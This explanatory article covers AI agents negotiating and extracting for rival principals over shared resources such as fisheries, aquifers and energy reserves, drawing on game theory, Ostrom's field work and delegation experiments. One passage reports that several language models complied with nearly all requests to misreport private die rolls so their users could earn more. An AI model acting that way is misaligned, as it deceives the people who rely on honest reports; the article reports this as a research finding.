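# AI agents negotiating for rival parties over a shared resource that can run out

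## How does a shared resource run out, and what would sustain it?

Many parties can use a common-pool resource, it is hard to exclude any of them, and whatever one party takes is unavailable to the rest. Fisheries, aquifers, forests and irrigation systems are the usual examples. Economists have studied since the 1950s why users so often deplete such resources, and later field researchers studied why some users do not. Both lines of research are relevant to a newer arrangement, in which each party has an AI agent draw on the resource and bargain over it. The party is called the agent's principal, and the agent is its delegate.

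*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that send requests to one online service. The service can answer only a limited number at a time. Each assistant can send requests as fast as its user would like or hold back, but if too many go at full speed, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on limits. They also decide too quickly for users to approve each step, so a user can only set a general policy. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents, each responsible for one party's electricity supply, draw at night on a shared reserve that renewable energy refills by day.

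The group succeeds if the resource lasts and its users get close to the most it can yield over time. Survival alone is too weak a test, since a group that never touched the resource would pass it. A principal succeeds if its agent, within its instructions, gets the principal as much as possible over the period that matters to the principal. The two goals can conflict, as when an assistant floods a shared service with requests in the last hour its user will ever need it, which helps the user but harms everyone else.

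### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built to test language models. It includes a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton cap. If the stock of fish falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

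The sustainable yield is the most the fishers can take in one month without starting the next with a smaller stock. With a stock of h tons and a total catch of x, the remainder h − x doubles, so they need 2(h − x) ≥ h, which gives x ≤ h/2. From a full lake they can take 50 tons, or 10 each, and the remaining 50 tons doubles to 100. Taking less than that gains them nothing later, because the stock can't grow past 100 tons.

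If one fisher takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, the total catch is 60 tons. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, and the sustainable yield drops to 40. If nobody retaliates and everyone then settles for an equal share of the new yield, each fisher gets 8 tons a month from then on. The one who overfished gains 10 tons once and loses 2 tons in every later month.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the discount factor b, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. The lost fish are worth 2b + 2b² + 2b³ + … = 2b/(1 − b). Overfishing is the better choice when this total is less than 10, which is true when b is below 5/6.

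The size of the extra catch makes no difference. With N fishers, an extra e tons leaves 50 − e in the water, the next stock is 100 − 2e, and the new yield is 50 − e, so each fisher loses e/N a month. The extra catch pays when

e > (e/N) · b/(1 − b), that is, when b < N/(N + 1).

The threshold is 2/3 for two fishers, 5/6 for five and about 0.99 for a hundred. It is easier to judge as an interest rate. With N fishers, overfishing pays when money earns more than 1/N a month. For five fishers that is 20 per cent a month, and hardly anyone is that impatient. For a hundred it is 1 per cent a month, or a little under 13 per cent a year, which is a plausible return for a business. Adding users can therefore endanger a safe lake even if nobody becomes greedier.

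A sole owner of the lake would overfish only if b were below 1/2. So the five fishers are in a social dilemma when b is between 1/2 and 5/6, because each gains by taking more but all are worse off when everyone does.

All this depends on what the others do next. If they choose to rebuild the stock, the five take 30 tons from the 80 in the lake the following month, which leaves 50 and lets the lake refill. Each gives up 4 tons once, so the fisher who took 10 extra comes out ahead at any discount factor. Forgiveness restores the lake in the short run but gives fishers a reason to overfish again.

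A harsher response would not lower the threshold in this lake. A fisher can take 60 tons in a single month, which is everything the other four leave, and after that there is no fishery left to use as punishment. Taking 60 tons now is better than 10 tons a month forever when 60 > 10/(1 − b), which again means b below 5/6. Below that figure, no threat about future catches can keep the five to equal shares, so they would need something from outside the lake, such as an enforceable fine.

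A known last month makes matters much worse. Suppose all five fishers know the fishing ends after month 12. Any fish left in the water then are worth nothing to them, so the group does best by taking 50 tons a month for eleven months and all 100 in the twelfth, or 130 tons each. Willis and colleagues also find that the best plan in their commons game is restraint until the final round, then full extraction. Self-interested fishers will not follow this plan. In month 12 each takes as much as he can, whatever happened before, so restraint in month 11 earns nothing from the others. A ton left in the water that month becomes two tons, but five people compete for them, and the fisher who left it can expect only 0.4 tons. Each therefore takes as much as he can in month 11 too. The same reasoning then applies to month 10 and every month before it, so each fisher takes 20 tons in month 1 and the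 lake is finished. This reasoning requires a known end date. If there is instead a chance each month that the fishing will stop, that chance works like a lower discount factor.

### The fish war

The lake example takes the others' responses as given. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) instead have each user plan its catch knowing that the other will respond to the stock that remains. If the users leave an amount y in the water, the next stock is y^a, where the growth exponent a is between 0 and 1 and the units are chosen so that an unfished stock settles at 1. A user's payoff in each period is the logarithm of its catch, so each additional fish is worth less than the one before, and the payoff falls without limit as the catch approaches zero. Users base their choices only on the current stock, and they are in equilibrium when no user can do better by changing only its own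 plan.

Each user then takes a fixed fraction of the stock. The fraction, call it s, follows from one condition, which says that a user must be indifferent between catching one more fish and leaving it to breed:

1 − Ns = ab · [1 − (N − 1)s].

On the left is the share of the stock that stays in the water. The bracket on the right is the share of the next stock that the user's rivals will not take. A user who leaves a fish gets only that part of the benefit, and so leaves fewer. Solving for s gives the fraction that Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2012), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, state for N users:

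s = (1 − ab) / (N − (N − 1)ab).

A planner who managed the whole fishery would have no rivals, so the bracket would be 1 and the planner would take 1 − ab in total. The table sets ab at 0.9. Its last two columns also depend on a and b separately, and they use b = 0.95, which makes a about 0.947.

| Who decides | Each takes | Total taken per period | Long-run stock, planner = 100 | Long-run total catch, planner = 100 |
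|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Two rivals | 9.1% | 18.2% | 18 | 33 |
| Five rivals | 7.1% | 35.7% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each of the five rivals takes a smaller fraction of the stock than each of the two, and could sincerely describe itself as more restrained. But together the five take nearly twice the fraction that the two do, over a third of a stock that has shrunk to almost nothing. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), an earlier version of the same paper, proves that adding users raises the total take in every game of this type where catches are proportional to the stock, so the pattern does not depend on logarithms.

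The stock in this model never quite reaches zero, because y^a rises steeply when y is tiny. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, therefore also looked at a stock that grows by a constant multiple. At moderate growth rates, two rivals can fish that stock to extinction when better-coordinated users would preserve it. If the stock doubles, as in the lake, but has no cap, two rivals run it down when b is below 2/3, and N rivals do so when b is below N/(N + 1). This is the same threshold as in the lake, though the payoff and the derivation are different.

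The logarithm also makes the last-period problem less severe. With two periods to go and ab still at 0.9, five rivals together take 85 per cent of the stock, while a planner would take 53 per cent. The rivals overuse the stock heavily, but they leave some fish for the final period because a logarithmic payoff makes a catch of zero infinitely bad.

Much of the later work uses two benchmarks, the social planner and open access. The social planner is a single decision-maker who sets everyone's use to maximise the group's total payoff. Under open access, each user maximises its own payoff and nobody regulates use. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace the planner to Anthony Scott's sole owner of 1955, and open access to H. Scott Gordon's fishery of 1954, in which competing users dissipate the whole surplus the resource could have generated. The gap between the benchmarks measures how much the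 group loses through rivalry, and it varies considerably between models. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) identifies games of the Levhari–Mirman type in which rivals take too little rather than too much, although their payoffs still fall short of the best possible. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) shows that an unmanaged commons escapes destruction if its users are few relative to the cost of harvesting. This result offers little reassurance where the users are software and one more request costs almost nothing.

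Amir and Nannerup find that two rivals who must commit at the outset to a catch for every period choose exactly the planner's total. The reason lies in the bracket above. A rival who watches the stock will take part of any fish you leave, but if the rival's tonnage is already fixed, the whole benefit of your restraint comes back to you. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could collect such schedules and penalise departures from them. The result needs a predictable resource and users who affect one another only through the stock, which narrows its use considerably. But it does show that the harm in the fish war comes from users reacting to one another, not from selfish aims alone.

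### Hardin's ruin and Ostrom's exceptions

The best-known account of the problem is more pessimistic than either model. *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from Hardin's 1968 essay in *Science*, describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, worth nearly +1 to him, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all."

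Hardin's calculation omits that the herdsman bears his share of the loss again every season. In the lake example with five fishers, one who overfishes by 10 tons has lost that much after five months. From then on he is worse off for having overfished, unless he hardly cares about the future. Hardin's conclusion holds for people who are very impatient, very numerous or near a known end. For others, it is one of several possible outcomes.

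The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues reviewed more than 500 case studies of shared resources and coded those with enough detail on who used a resource and under what rules. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. No single rule explained success, but the lasting arrangements shared broader features: clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a say for the users in making the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and increased for repeat offenses.

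Cooperation did not come naturally in the laboratory experiments run by Ostrom's group. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. If each acted in self-interest, they were predicted to put a total of 64 tokens into the resource, while 36 would have been best for the group. Strangers who could not talk put in even more than 64. When they could meet face to face between rounds, they agreed on lower use and mostly kept to it, though the agreements were not binding. Ostrom and her co-authors concluded that the gloomy predictions hold up reasonably well where people do not know one another and cannot communicate, which is close to the situation of the assistants sharing the online service.

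### Why patient users can hold back

Game theory suggests that self-interested parties might restrain themselves if they will meet again, because each can make its future behaviour depend on what the others do now. A fisher who would gain from overfishing this month may still hold back if the others would respond by overfishing for years. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a general version of this idea in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If players repeat the same game forever and are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. With more than two players, the result also requires a technical condition.

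A fishery's stock changes, so its users don't play quite the same game every month. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, applied the idea to the fish war. His users agree on a moderate catch and threaten to return to the fish war permanently if anyone exceeds it. Such threats can leave everybody better off, though severe defections limit what they can achieve, much as the 60-ton grab does in the lake. Working from Cave's results, Amir and Nannerup give the condition under which two users can hold each other to the planner's catch, and the values in the table satisfy it.

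The argument holds only if users can see or infer past catches and expect to go on sharing the resource. They must also believe the threat, even though carrying it out hurts the people who made it. Ostrom's group found no case among those it coded where users relied on permanent punishment, and real communities used small, escalating penalties instead.

Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If four fishers are about to empty a lake, the fifth gains nothing by leaving his share in it. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that maximal exploitation is an equilibrium when there are enough users. It also presents equilibria in which the stock stays close to its efficient level for any chosen length of time. Negotiation could determine which of these outcomes the users reach.

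### Miscalculation and self-interest

We cannot tell from an empty lake alone why its users overfished. They may have misjudged how much they could safely take. If all five fishers take 11 tons a month instead of 10, believing the extra ton is harmless, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then to 70, then to 30, and in the fourth month there is not enough left for everyone's 11 tons. A 10 per cent error ruins the fishery this quickly because the catch stays fixed while the stock shrinks, so each shortfall is more than double the one before. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses in their simulations to a similar cause, the models' inability to work out how their catches would later affect the group.

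The other cause is self-interest. Users who fully understand the lake still take more because it benefits them. Willis and colleagues warn of this problem when they write that competent agents, acting rationally for their principals, can produce poor results for everyone.

An agent that miscounts fails its own principal as well as the others, and a more capable model or a plain statement of the sustainable yield might fix the problem. An agent that overfishes below the patience threshold is doing its job, so a more capable model will not help. The only remedy is to change how much its principal gains from restraint.

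Experiments can partly separate overuse caused by mistakes from overuse caused by incentives. An agent alone on the lake has no rival to exploit or fear, so if it overfishes when its principal's discount factor is above 1/2, it has made a mistake. If agents stop overfishing once told the yield, they probably overfished out of ignorance. Overuse that appears only when rivals arrive suggests that the cause is incentives or mistrust. An agent that mistrusts its rivals may understand the lake and prefer restraint, but still overfish because it expects them to.

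Whether an agent's impatience is an error depends on its principal's needs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed both benchmarks for their energy reserve and found that at a discount factor of 0.95, even open access sustains it. Patient self-interest therefore cannot explain a collapse under those conditions, and an agent that drains the reserve anyway is acting as though later supply mattered less. That may be what the principal asked for if it needs power tonight and has little use for it next month, but not if it needs power all year.

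## What changes when each party sends an agent to bargain?

A user who delegates its decisions chooses whom to send and what to tell them, and can use that choice to gain an advantage over the other users. Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, first in companies whose shareholders leave decisions to a chief executive, and later in negotiations and in environmental policy, where voters elect governments that set or negotiate pollution limits. They call it strategic delegation when a party deliberately picks a delegate whose aims differ from its own.

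### Sending someone who cares less

Suppose two towns pump from one aquifer and each could cut back. Choose the units so that every unit of water left underground is worth 1 to each town, whichever town left it there. A town that cuts its pumping by an amount a loses a²/2, so each further unit it cuts brings a larger loss. A town acting alone cuts until the loss from cutting slightly more would equal its own gain, which happens at a = 1. Each town benefits from both cuts, so each ends up with 2 − ½ = 1.5. Together they would do best to cut 2 each, which would give each town 4 − 2 = 2. They would sign that agreement if they bargained in person.

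Now let each town send a delegate who puts a weight w on saved water, where the town itself would put 1. The delegates settle on the cuts that maximise their combined payoff as they see it. One side then pays the other, so that both delegates gain equally compared with no agreement. Each town cuts w_A + w_B, and A receives a payment of ¾(w_B² − w_A²), or makes one if the figure is negative. Writing s for w_A + w_B, town A's own payoff is

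2s − s²/2 + ¾(w_B² − w_A²),

and A picks the delegate for whom 2 − s − (3/2)w_A = 0. If B sends someone who shares its values (w_B = 1), A's best choice is a delegate with w_A = 0.4. If both towns choose this way, both settle on 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Who bargains | Each town cuts | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; each town acts alone | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The towns themselves | 2 | 2 | 2 |
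| A's careless delegate and B's faithful one | 1.4 | 2.45 | 1.19 |
| Two strategically chosen delegates | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

A gains because the careless delegate changes the disagreement point, what each side would get if the talks failed. Without a deal, this delegate would cut only 0.4, leaving B with 0.9. So B pays 0.63 for a weak agreement that leaves it worse off than if nobody had bargained. When both towns send careless delegates, the payments cancel out and nearly three-quarters of the gain from bargaining is lost.

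In this example, A has a reason to send a careless delegate only because the delegates will bargain. If each acted alone, B's delegate would cut by 1 whatever A's did. *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) models voters who gain by supporting candidates less green than themselves, because the winners will negotiate the treaty. In the extreme case of "global" pollution, the winners ignore the environment and the treaty achieves nothing. If governments cannot negotiate, and voters know it, the elected politicians can be greener, the damage lower and the median voter better off than with bargaining. The aquifer example is milder, since 1.63 is still more than 1.5. How much an agreement still achieves depends on the costs of cutting back and on how the delegates divide the gains.

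Principals can be tempted to send agents who care less about harm than they do, even when the agents don't bargain. *Strategic Delegation and Non-cooperative International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2015) models countries whose delegates set emissions independently, where each extra unit of pollution can do more harm than the last. When it does, if one country's delegate emits more, the other's cuts back because further pollution has become more harmful. Both principals therefore send delegates who care less about that harm than they do, although both would be better off if neither did.

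A small example illustrates the size of the loss. Let each user's payoff be e − e²/2 − (3/8)E², where e is its own use, E is total use, and the last term is the damage. Two users acting for themselves take 0.4 each and get a payoff of 0.08 each. If they send delegates, each user does best by choosing one who cares two-thirds as much about the damage as it does. Use then rises to 0.5 each and the payoff falls to zero, the same as if neither had used the resource.

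Principals sometimes have the opposite incentive. Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, consider modest treaties, whose members take into account only a fraction of the harm they do one another. If that fraction is a half, a member country gains by sending a delegate who is twice as worried about the damage as it is, because the other members then give its losses twice as much weight. If the principals decide whether to join before they choose delegates, the greener delegates exactly cancel out the treaty's modesty, and membership stays as small as it would be under an ambitious treaty. If the delegates also decide whether to join, every country joins a modest enough treaty, and the result is the best possible for the principals.

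Both kinds of strategic delegation are easier with an AI agent than with an elected representative. Voters can choose only among the candidates who stand, whereas someone instructing an AI agent can use one sentence to set whatever weight they want the agent to give to preserving the aquifer, and can change it before the next negotiation.

### Whether the other side can see the instructions

Town B pays the careless delegate because it believes he would cut only 0.4 if the talks failed. If B couldn't see his instructions, A could claim the same of any delegate, and B would have little reason to believe it. This problem doesn't arise in Spycher and Winkler's model, which assumes that everyone knows everyone's preferences, but it does arise with AI agents because their instructions are usually private.

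Visible instructions can also support cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study players who hire agents under contracts that are common knowledge. They prove that suitable contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium of the game, even when every player is self-interested. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

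The aquifer shows how a contract might do this, though the proof is more general. Suppose town A publicly binds its delegate to match whatever cut B's delegate will make, up to 2. If B's delegate cuts by x, A's does too, and B gets 2x − x²/2. That is largest at x = 2, so B has no reason to send a careless delegate. But if A's delegate can't find out what B's will do and trusts it to cut 2, B can secretly tell its delegate to cut 1 and collect 2.5 instead of 2.

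In both the treaty models and the contract model, each side can see what kind of delegate it faces, but the models reach opposite conclusions. In the treaty models, a principal chooses only how much its delegate cares about the resource, and a delegate who cares less is a constant threat. A contract can also make the delegate's behaviour depend on what the other side does. Publishing an AI agent's instructions would therefore help protect the resource only if they include a conditional promise. An agent openly told to get as much water as possible would pose the same threat as a delegate who cares less, and the threat would be more credible.

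Contracts that rivals can't observe are weaker commitments, though not always useless. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) finds that such a contract can't commit an agent if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between a principal and its agent, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Rivals then expect the agent to do whatever is best for its principal, as if the principal had played in person. But Katz argues that these conditions typically fail. A firm may pay its agent in an unusual way to keep him working hard or to share risk, and those terms can also commit him in his dealings with others. For example, a fishing company might pay its captain a flat wage to spare him the risk of a bad season, which also means he gains nothing from overfishing.

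Principals might also rewrite a contract after showing it to one another. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* looks at two competing firms whose contracts with their managers can be renegotiated until the managers start to compete. The contracts keep their strategic value, and many more outcomes become possible, including the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. The firms can reach that outcome because each knows that they will otherwise fall back on the ordinary delegation equilibrium. The final contracts must still be common knowledge before the managers start to compete.

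For an AI agent, that means a rival must know that the instructions it is shown are the agent's actual instructions and that the agent's principal can't secretly replace them. The agent must also follow them, which is not certain. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

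A principal can do badly because its agent served it poorly, or because all the agents served their principals well but interfered with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to distinguish these causes. In a delegation game, only the agents act, and they choose their actions according to their own payoffs, but the principals' payoffs determine how good the result is.

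In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the beach road to itself. If both take the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. The cars' average payoff is therefore 4 if they split up and 3 if both take the motorway. Control fails if a car takes the motorway although its passenger would rather see the beach, or if it aims for the right road but miscalculates. If both cars take the motorway and sit in traffic, they have failed to cooperate, even if each is doing what its passenger wants.

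Sourbut and colleagues separate aims from ability in both kinds of failure, and define a measure between 0 and 1 for each. The last column applies them to a fishery.

| Measure | What it compares | A low score in a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent's preferences with its principal's | The agent maximises this month's catch for an owner who wants a living for years |
| Individual capability | What the agent gets with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | The agent misjudges how fast fish breed |
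| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group of agents | One agent's gain is mostly another's loss |
| Collective capability | What the group achieves with its worst equilibrium and its best possible outcome | The agents all want a quota but can't agree on one |

Any combination of scores is possible, so good control does not ensure good cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which both agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly rational, but the only equilibrium wastes almost everything the group could have had. They also show that in some games, fully rational agents would reach the ideal result, but agents that each fall slightly short of their best response can end up close to the worst possible one. The fishers who took 11 tons instead of 10 were in a similar position.

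Perfect individual alignment and perfect capability, both individual and collective, guarantee that no principal could do better without another doing worse, but they don't guarantee the highest total welfare. The agents may give the parties weights that don't match how much each has at stake. If one household needs water to drink and another wants it for a lawn, two agents that treat the requests as equally urgent can reach an efficient compromise that leaves the first household thirsty. The total is sure to be as high as possible if the strength of the agents' preferences is proportional to that of their principals', or if collective alignment is perfect too, so that all the agents want the same thing.

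To test the measures, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one score while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each score rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from observed play. To estimate capability, they assume an observer can watch the agents together and also alone, as in the test that puts a single agent on the lake.

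The framework's score for individual alignment can be misleading when principals delegate strategically. The careless delegate whom town A sends to bargain would score low because he does not share A's preferences, but A chose him for that reason, and he gets A more than a faithful delegate would. Sourbut and colleagues say they do not focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agents. When principals do respond, a low score may reflect a deliberate decision rather than a loss of control.

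### People who program their delegates

Several experiments have examined how real people choose and instruct delegates. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, recruited 460 people online and put them in 115 groups of four. Everyone started with 40 coins and could pay up to 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 80, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they had a 50 per cent chance of losing it. If everyone paid a fair share of 20, each person was certain to keep 20, which is also what each would keep on average if nobody paid anything.

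In 44 groups, people played for themselves. In the other 71, each person programmed a simple agent before the game and could not change it afterwards. They set its first payment and how much it would pay in response to the others' average payment in the previous round. They could also have it switch to a second set of responses once the account passed an amount they chose. In some groups, each payment could only be 0, 2 or 4, while in others it could be any whole number from 0 to 4.

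Delegating groups succeeded less often. In the first game, 42 of 71 (59 per cent) reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 (84 per cent) of the groups that played for themselves. Low average contributions do not explain the difference. With three options, delegating groups contributed 91.78 on average, well over the target and significantly more than groups without agents. With five options, average contributions did not differ significantly, yet only about half of the delegating groups succeeded, compared with 91 per cent of the others.

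Terrucha and colleagues describe this as a lack of precision. The agents aimed at about the right total, but the groups' results varied widely around it. A group that ends on 76 fails just as one that ends on 20 does. People playing by hand can see in the ninth round that they are a few coins short and make up the difference. The agents had no setting for the number of rounds left, and nobody could step in.

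The participants then played an unannounced second game with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them. Delegating groups with three options now averaged 79.85, almost exactly the target. People whose delegating group had failed in the first game raised their contributions far more than people whose group had succeeded. Among the groups without agents, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, as if their members had given up on one another. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who set a policy in advance are less likely to act out of anger, and may read a low contribution as a mistake in someone's program. Before the second game, delegating participants could see how the others had programmed their agents, and hardly any had written one that always contributed the same amount.

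This game is a threshold public good: the players pay into an account with a fixed, known target. The account never grows by itself, and anything above 80 is wasted. In a harvest such as a fishery, an agent that holds back too much usually leaves more fish for next month, and one that takes slightly too much shrinks the stock without ending the season. Programming errors might matter less there, but they could also matter more, because a mistake the principal can't correct would carry over from month to month.

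An earlier experiment with a similar game suggested the opposite. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave groups of six a target of 120 and a 90 per cent risk of losing everything if they missed it. Of the groups that played for themselves, 66.7 per cent succeeded, compared with 87 per cent when people picked one of five ready-made agents and 87.5 per cent when they customised their own.

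Those percentages come from few groups. Without agents, 8 of 12 groups succeeded, and in the two delegation treatments combined, 20 of 23 did. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in six. The stakes differed too. With a 90 per cent risk, a person who pays nothing in a failing group can expect to keep only 4 coins, so almost everyone wants the group to succeed and the main difficulty is coordination. The ready-made agents also stopped paying once the group had reached the target, and one of them, a "compensator", paid only when the others had paid no more than their share. In an earlier version of the study, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, people most often picked the compensator and the agent that always paid 2.

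Any benefit of delegating to an agent may come mostly from deciding in advance what to do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. De Melo and colleagues found the same when they simply asked people to say in advance what they would do in each situation. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when they deal with one another directly. Bargaining over an aquifer is more like the activities in those studies than like collecting for a common fund. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question.

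### What people ask their delegates to do

What changes may depend partly on how precisely people have to tell their agents what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the number they reported after a private die roll, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 per cent were when they had to write a rule telling a machine what to report for each roll. Only about 15 per cent were honest when they set the machine's goal with a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

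Köbis and colleagues found that people who gave instructions in ordinary language asked for cheating about as often as those who wrote rules. They found no evidence that these people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents. Human agents often refused outright, even though refusing cost them money, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024, complied with 98 per cent of such requests. Of the remedies tried, the most effective was a line at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade the models to misreport die rolls.

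Overusing a resource differs from misreporting a die roll in that it may break no rule and feel less like cheating. Still, a fishing company that would never write "take more than our share" might be willing to tell its agent to maximise profit. Rivals could read that instruction and still not know how much the agent will take.

The person who instructs an agent affects the outcome, sometimes in ways nobody intends. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes an experimental marketplace in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. Although the agents were built on the same technology, their results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The writer's personality and gender helped predict the results even though the agents had no access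 to either, and some of the patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators. People also differed in what the paper calls "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what they want. In a shared fishery, the least fluent owners could end up with the smallest catches under a quota their own agents had agreed to.

A party that sends an agent to bargain might not find out that it got a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for a separate agent, and the agents made the deals. Two of the four parallel markets used only the Opus model, and the other two mixed Opus with Haiku. According to Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces*, the models differed in how well they did, and users didn't notice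 when they had done worse. A party that doesn't notice has no reason to change its instructions or its agent.

### How much control people keep

Most of these experiments made people hand all their decisions to an agent, which many people don't want to do. In the 2021 version of the collective-risk study, Domingos and colleagues asked participants who had used agents whether they would do so again. Most said they would rather play themselves, although fewer of the groups that played without agents had succeeded.

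Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, let people decide turn by turn. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips, and each player knew privately what the colours were worth to them. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player without asking. Afterwards, 44 per cent said they would choose the adviser for another game, and 19 per cent said they would choose the delegate.

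Groups with access to the delegate nevertheless did best. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain from trade, they scored 0.084 higher than groups without AI, which had averaged 0.537 in an earlier study. The adviser and the coach made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but after they correct for testing three kinds of help, the probability of seeing such a result by chance rises from 0.033 to 0.10. Groups were also not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, since those without it came from the earlier study.

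Their explanation is that people often did not follow good advice. The model's proposals created more value than the players' own, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored them in favour of cautious swaps that looked even. Time pressure probably contributed, because the model took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. The delegates also seem to have helped people who did not use them, since trades that players proposed by hand were worth more in the games with delegates than in the others.

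In a three-player chip-trading game, a trade needs the consent of both traders and takes no chips from the third player. But two towns that strike a deal over an aquifer can leave a third town with less water, so an agent that is good at finding deals will not necessarily be good for the aquifer.

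## What do agents that learn by trial and error do to a shared resource?

People wrote the rules or instructions for most of the delegates described above. A principal could instead give an agent only a score, such as the size of its own catch, and let it learn by trial and error what raises that score. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that earned more reward.

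In Q-learning, one common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of all the reward it can expect after taking action a when it observes o. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + b · max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, o′ is what it observes next, the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take then, and b is the discount factor. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random in case something else works better.

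Independent learners each run a method like this in the same environment and treat one another as part of that environment. If one overfishes, it eventually bears its share of the loss, but the rest falls on the other agents, whose rewards its estimate leaves out. The agents also keep changing as they learn, so what one learned about restraint may no longer be true. An agent that leaves fish in the water while the others are emptying the lake learns that restraint earns no reward, and it may have stopped trying restraint by the time it would help.

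### The apple orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put agents that learn by trial and error into a simple video game. The agents move around an orchard and get one point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple can grow back, at a rate that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
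|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If an empty square has three apples near it and an agent eats one of them, the expected wait for a new apple to grow there rises from 20 steps to 100. The agent gains a point, but every agent that feeds in that part of the orchard shares the delay. A patch with no apples left stays empty until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

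Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target can't eat while it is away, and the shooter has spent time aiming. The agents have no other way to deal with one another. Perolat and colleagues point out that people usually settle such problems by bargaining, building consensus or appealing to officials, which their agents cannot do.

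They tracked the group with four measures. Efficiency is the number of apples the group eats per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it equals 1 when all the agents eat the same amount. Sustainability is the average time at which the agents eat their apples, which is later if the orchard lasts. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

An agent alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal route that kept the apples growing. Agents that learn by trial and error can therefore sustain a resource when no other agent is using it, at least on a small scale.

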